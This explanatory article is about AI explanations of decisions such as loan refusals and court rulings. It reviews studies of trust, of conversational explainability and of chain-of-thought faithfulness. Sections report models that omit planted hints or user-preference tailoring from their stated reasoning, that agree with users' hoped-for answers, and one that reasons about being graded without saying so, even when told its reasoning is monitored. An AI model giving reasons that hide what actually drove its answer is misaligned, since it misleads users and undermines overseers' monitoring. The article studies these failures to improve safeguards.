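An explanation that makes a decision feel fair might also persuade people to accept a wrong one. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a relevant experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

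On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they read how it reached its recommendation. Both averages were still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants who read an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average.

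Whether this is good or bad depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20 of 100 applicants, and that explanations reduce the number of appeals from 64 to 40. Two very different explanations could have that effect:

| | No explanation | Explanation that informs | Explanation that pacifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
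| Rightly refused applicants who appeal | 48 of 80 | 24 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| All appeals | 64 | 40 | 40 |

The informative explanation helps 24 people avoid a hopeless appeal, and nobody gives up a justified one. The pacifying explanation leads eight people to give up an appeal they should have made. The averages from the court experiment are consistent with either pattern because they combine sound and mistaken rulings.

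Participants' feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. A court can explain a mistaken ruling just as respectfully as a sound one, so trust that comes from feeling respected is a poor guide to whether an appeal would succeed. A better experiment would give some participants a ruling with a discoverable error, such as a false entry in the case file, and count how many find it and appeal.

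People might also behave differently when their own money or freedom is at stake. *AI and justice* (2026), the Nuffield Foundation's review of UK evidence, found no study of how AI affected people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted justice process. The evaluations it found covered the people who operate the systems instead.

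## Can a language model fit its explanation to each person?

The refused loan applicant may want to ask what counts as debt, or whether paying off €1,000 would be enough. Unlike a letter, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can answer such questions immediately, in words that suit the applicant. How far the applicant can trust the answer depends partly on whether the model is describing another system's calculation or explaining an answer of its own.

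### Putting another system's calculation into words

For the loan formula, the process could look like this:

1. The formula produces a score of 35.
2. SHAP attributes −10 points to income, −3 to debt and −10 to the missed payment.
3. Software puts these numbers into a prompt and asks for an explanation that suits an applicant with no financial training.
4. The language model writes the explanation.
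5. The applicant asks a follow-up question, and the model either requests a new calculation or answers from the text it already has.

An unsuitable reference applicant can mislead people at the second step, before the language model is involved. At the third, the software may fetch the wrong person's file. At the fourth, the model may misstate a number or add a reason it was not given. The last step is risky because the answer may not be in the text. A model told only that debt lowered the applicant's score by 3 points might conclude that paying off debt can never make up a 5-point shortfall, although reducing the debt to €3,330 would be enough.

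*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines how often the fourth step goes wrong. Every language model in the study stated at least 90 per cent of the input values correctly on every dataset, but the models were less accurate about whether an input had helped or harmed the person. In 86 per cent of these mistakes, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

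Some mistakes occurred because certain facts sound worse than they are. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but the models tended to describe it as a drawback. An applicant who believed this might open an account and lower their chances of getting credit. Models also misdescribed facts in ways that supported the decision. The mistakes were more common for some groups than for others because the facts that led to them were too. More expensive models made fewer mistakes.

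### Explaining its own answer

Suppose instead that the clerk pastes the application into a chatbot and asks whether to grant the loan. There is now no separate formula. The language model generates its reply a word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from the text so far. Many current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If the clerk asks for the reasons, the model generates an explanation the same way it generated everything else.

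The reasoning may leave out something in the application that affected the answer, and the later explanation may leave out something that was in the reasoning. The clerk has no table of contributions to check either against. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that written reasoning looks like a view into the model, so people may trust it more than they should. In medicine, for example, it could justify a diagnosis without revealing that the model had relied on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

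### The case for conversation

Miller describes everyday explanation as social, and a chatbot could offer some of the same back-and-forth. An applicant could start with one sentence and ask for the full calculation later. If they thought a "missed payment" included one that arrived a day late, a follow-up question might reveal the misunderstanding.

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) propose a field of "human-centered conversational" explainable AI. They argue that researchers still treat an explanation as something to hand over, although people increasingly receive explanations in dialogue. They conclude that designers should also consider timing, tone, what the person has said before, and how to recover when an explanation fails.

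In one scenario, a 72-year-old woman called Margaret asks a health app what she said that caused concern. The app replies with her average blood pressure and a medication score of 61 per cent. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she doesn't mention the problem to her doctor. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation three times without finding out what she has misunderstood.

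Their third scenario shows the danger. A travel assistant tells a man called David that it recommended a destination because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether these details affected the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to construct a reason afterwards. The paper is a call for research and contains no experiment, so evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

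### Dialogue compared with fixed displays

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether talking to a chatbot helps people understand feature attributions. Sixty people without expertise in explainable AI looked at explanations from three image classifiers and chose the one they expected to be most accurate. One group then spoke to a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, a second spoke to a general-purpose chatbot, and a third reread the explanations for 15 minutes, after which everyone chose again.

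The share of correct choices, averaged over the study's four explanation methods, rose from 46 to 67 per cent with the specialised chatbot, from 46 to 54 with the general one, and from 45 to 47 with rereading. But only five people used each combination of chatbot and explanation method, and the researchers had picked images for which the better classifier also had the more sensible explanation. Trust rose too, although reviewers found factual mistakes in about one in six of the specialised chatbot's answers.

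The people who reread the explanations had no help understanding them, so a good written guide might have worked as well as a chatbot. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a pilot study with 42 people. Participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of an interpretable model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Some could ask a chatbot about the model's charts, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

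When the researchers later tested them without this help, the chatbot group answered 50 per cent of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47 per cent. The chatbot group identified 34 per cent of the model's weak spots and the other group 31 per cent. Their predictions were about equally accurate, and none of these differences was significant. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and participants made only modest use of the help. Still, a lender can check a page of answers before publishing it, but can't check every reply from a chatbot in advance.

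*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured reliance by asking 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Four of the five groups could also explore explanations. The "questioning chat" in the table steered people towards the facts they had named as their own reasons. This idea was based on Miller's proposal to give evidence for and against a person's hypothesis.

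| What people had besides the advice | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 62 per cent | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50 per cent | 29 per cent | 65 per cent | 34 minutes |
| Chat with fixed options | 60 per cent | 23 per cent | 67 per cent | 52 minutes |
| Questioning chat with fixed options | 52 per cent | 26 per cent | 64 per cent | 45 minutes |
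| Chat with a language model | 48 per cent | 11 per cent | 63 per cent | 62 minutes |

People who talked to the language model spent nearly three times as long as those without explanations and were hardly more accurate. When their own decision was correct and the AI system disagreed, they gave it up almost nine times in ten. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the inputs that influenced the system most.

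These rates are less precise than they look, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up that was not in their registered plan, and that group used GPT-4, which is now old. A newer model might describe the explanations better, but it might also be more convincing when the advice is wrong.

People new to a subject may be the least able to notice a problem. In *Show Me How* (2025), novices found a chatbot's counterfactual explanations harder to understand than better-informed users did, but trusted the system about as much. The informed users tended to test the chatbot with detailed follow-up questions. One participant trusted it because they had seen no reason not to. This is weak evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy, because the participant might not have recognised such a reason.

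One clear advantage of dialogue over a crowded dashboard is that it can stay with the case a person asked about. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds both a chatbot and a dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease. When asked which input had contributed most to one patient's result, four of the five answered correctly with the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients.

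However, one participant who was asked about the predictive model described the chatbot's language model instead. All three participants the researchers interviewed wanted a combination of chat and dashboard. The study is very small, partly because the researchers excluded another five people over the quality of their responses.

### Testing reasoning with a planted hint

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by planting a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

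In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so readers can't assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

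Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on their family and training than on their size. When the hint was the user's own opinion, they acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time on average. If users reveal what they hope to hear, a model may therefore agree with them and give other reasons for its answer.

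Using a keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This gap is worrying because most people read only the answer. An auditor with access to the reasoning could have found many influences that an ordinary user would have missed. Many commercial models now show only a summary of their reasoning, so even an auditor may not see the original.

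The percentages depend on who or what does the marking. Young cites a comparison in which three automatic methods judged the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A higher figure in a newer study therefore doesn't necessarily mean progress.

### Preferences that the reasoning does not record

The newest large test comes closer to personalised explanation. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 downloadable models information about a user's political views, ethical outlook or expertise. The models answered a question on which the user would probably favour one side, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant looks up someone's emails. It was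 either a summary of the user's preference or raw material from which the model had to infer that preference.

When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this less often when the user's preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

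The test doesn't show that the user's preference caused each answer. Each answer could take one of two sides, and between 43 and 58 per cent took the user's side, so some probably matched by coincidence and there was no influence to record. But an assistant that fits its explanations to a person learns about them mainly from stored messages and past behaviour, and the record was poorest for those sources.

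According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report tests of their own models' faithfulness but measure it differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety reports. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded and does not always put this into words.

### What an imperfect explanation can still tell people

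A hint test checks for one omission, but reasoning that omits a hint may still be informative about everything else. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other language models then predicted that model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation.

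The score is the share of avoidable mistakes that the explanation removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so it scores 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations of their own answers were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that a language model has some access to what drives its own decisions.

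However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could either carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader relying on that principle would have predicted that it would carry on.

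The predictions came from language models, so the scores don't show how much a clerk or patient would learn. Two other kinds of test also found both useful and misleading explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changed one fact at a time in medical questions to see which facts affected the answers, and found that some explanations misstated which evidence had mattered.

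*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removed single steps from the reasoning. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks but 24 per cent on medical questions. An unnecessary step may still be a real reason, since a model can have several sufficient ones, but the reader can't assume that the answer depended on the step presented as decisive.

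### An explanation that suits its reader too well

A language model can use what a design team learns about its audience to make an explanation clearer, or to make it harder to doubt. One loan officer might be strict about missed payments, while another cares mostly about income. Each factor lowered the refused applicant's score by 10 points, so a chatbot could truthfully emphasise the missed payment to the first officer and income to the second. Each would hear the reason they already found convincing. If the missed payment were a clerical error, the first officer would have less reason to look into it.

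This risk is still partly an inference. He and colleagues adapted their questioning chat to each person's reasons, but they did this to make people reconsider those reasons, not to make the advice more convincing. People who used it resisted wrong advice about as rarely as those who used the ordinary fixed-option chat. Gema and colleagues tested models that could adapt, but no people read the answers. An experiment could settle the matter by giving two groups the same wrong advice, one with explanations fitted to each person's views and the other with a fixed explanation, and counting how many people in each group reject the advice.

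Until then, a team can at least keep changes to the wording separate from changes to the conclusion. An applicant benefits if the chatbot is given their preference for short sentences, or the fact that they read Turkish better than German. It doesn't need their political views or the answer they hope for.

### Safeguards

The strictest safeguard is to keep the language model away from the results. In Barbu and colleagues' system, the model only chooses which calculation to run and describes what it is about to do. Other software runs the calculation and inserts the result into a fixed template, so the model can't misquote it. The model can still choose the wrong calculation. In a test with 343 requests, the best of six models responded correctly to 90 per cent and the worst to 72 per cent. When a user had not named a patient, some models picked one without saying so. The user can see which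 calculation the model requested, and so has a chance to notice a mistake.

Fixed templates also remove much of the reason to use a language model, because everyone gets the results in the same words. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a compromise. One model writes freely, and another extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back any mistakes. This check targets the direction errors that were common in the loan and student narratives. But a text could get all three right and still claim, with no evidence in the table, that the applicant is careless with money.

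Links to sources let readers check claims. In a study of 30 health professionals that Barbu and colleagues cite, connecting a chatbot's explanations to scientific evidence helped people judge how far to trust it. The refused applicant would benefit most from a link to the record of the missed payment, with its date and account number. A source can show that a statement is true, but not that it influenced the answer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) presents a display where readers go through the reasoning step by step and mark any errors, which at least makes checking part of the task.

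A chatbot should also state how uncertain an answer is, but a figure that the model makes up on request is just more generated text. ChatGPT-5's probabilities failed to help people with law-school questions in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who had asked the model to write down its confidence in each option and had not adjusted the figures to match its accuracy. The lender can get a better figure from its own repayment records.

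The last safeguard is to keep the content fixed while the wording varies. Every version of the lender's explanation would include the score, the threshold, the three inputs and the level of debt at which the applicant would have been approved. The lender could then give different versions to different applicants and ask them all which facts it used, what would have changed the result, and what they would do if one of the facts were wrong. If readers of the friendliest version are less likely to notice a missed payment recorded by mistake, the wording has affected their understanding as well as the tone.
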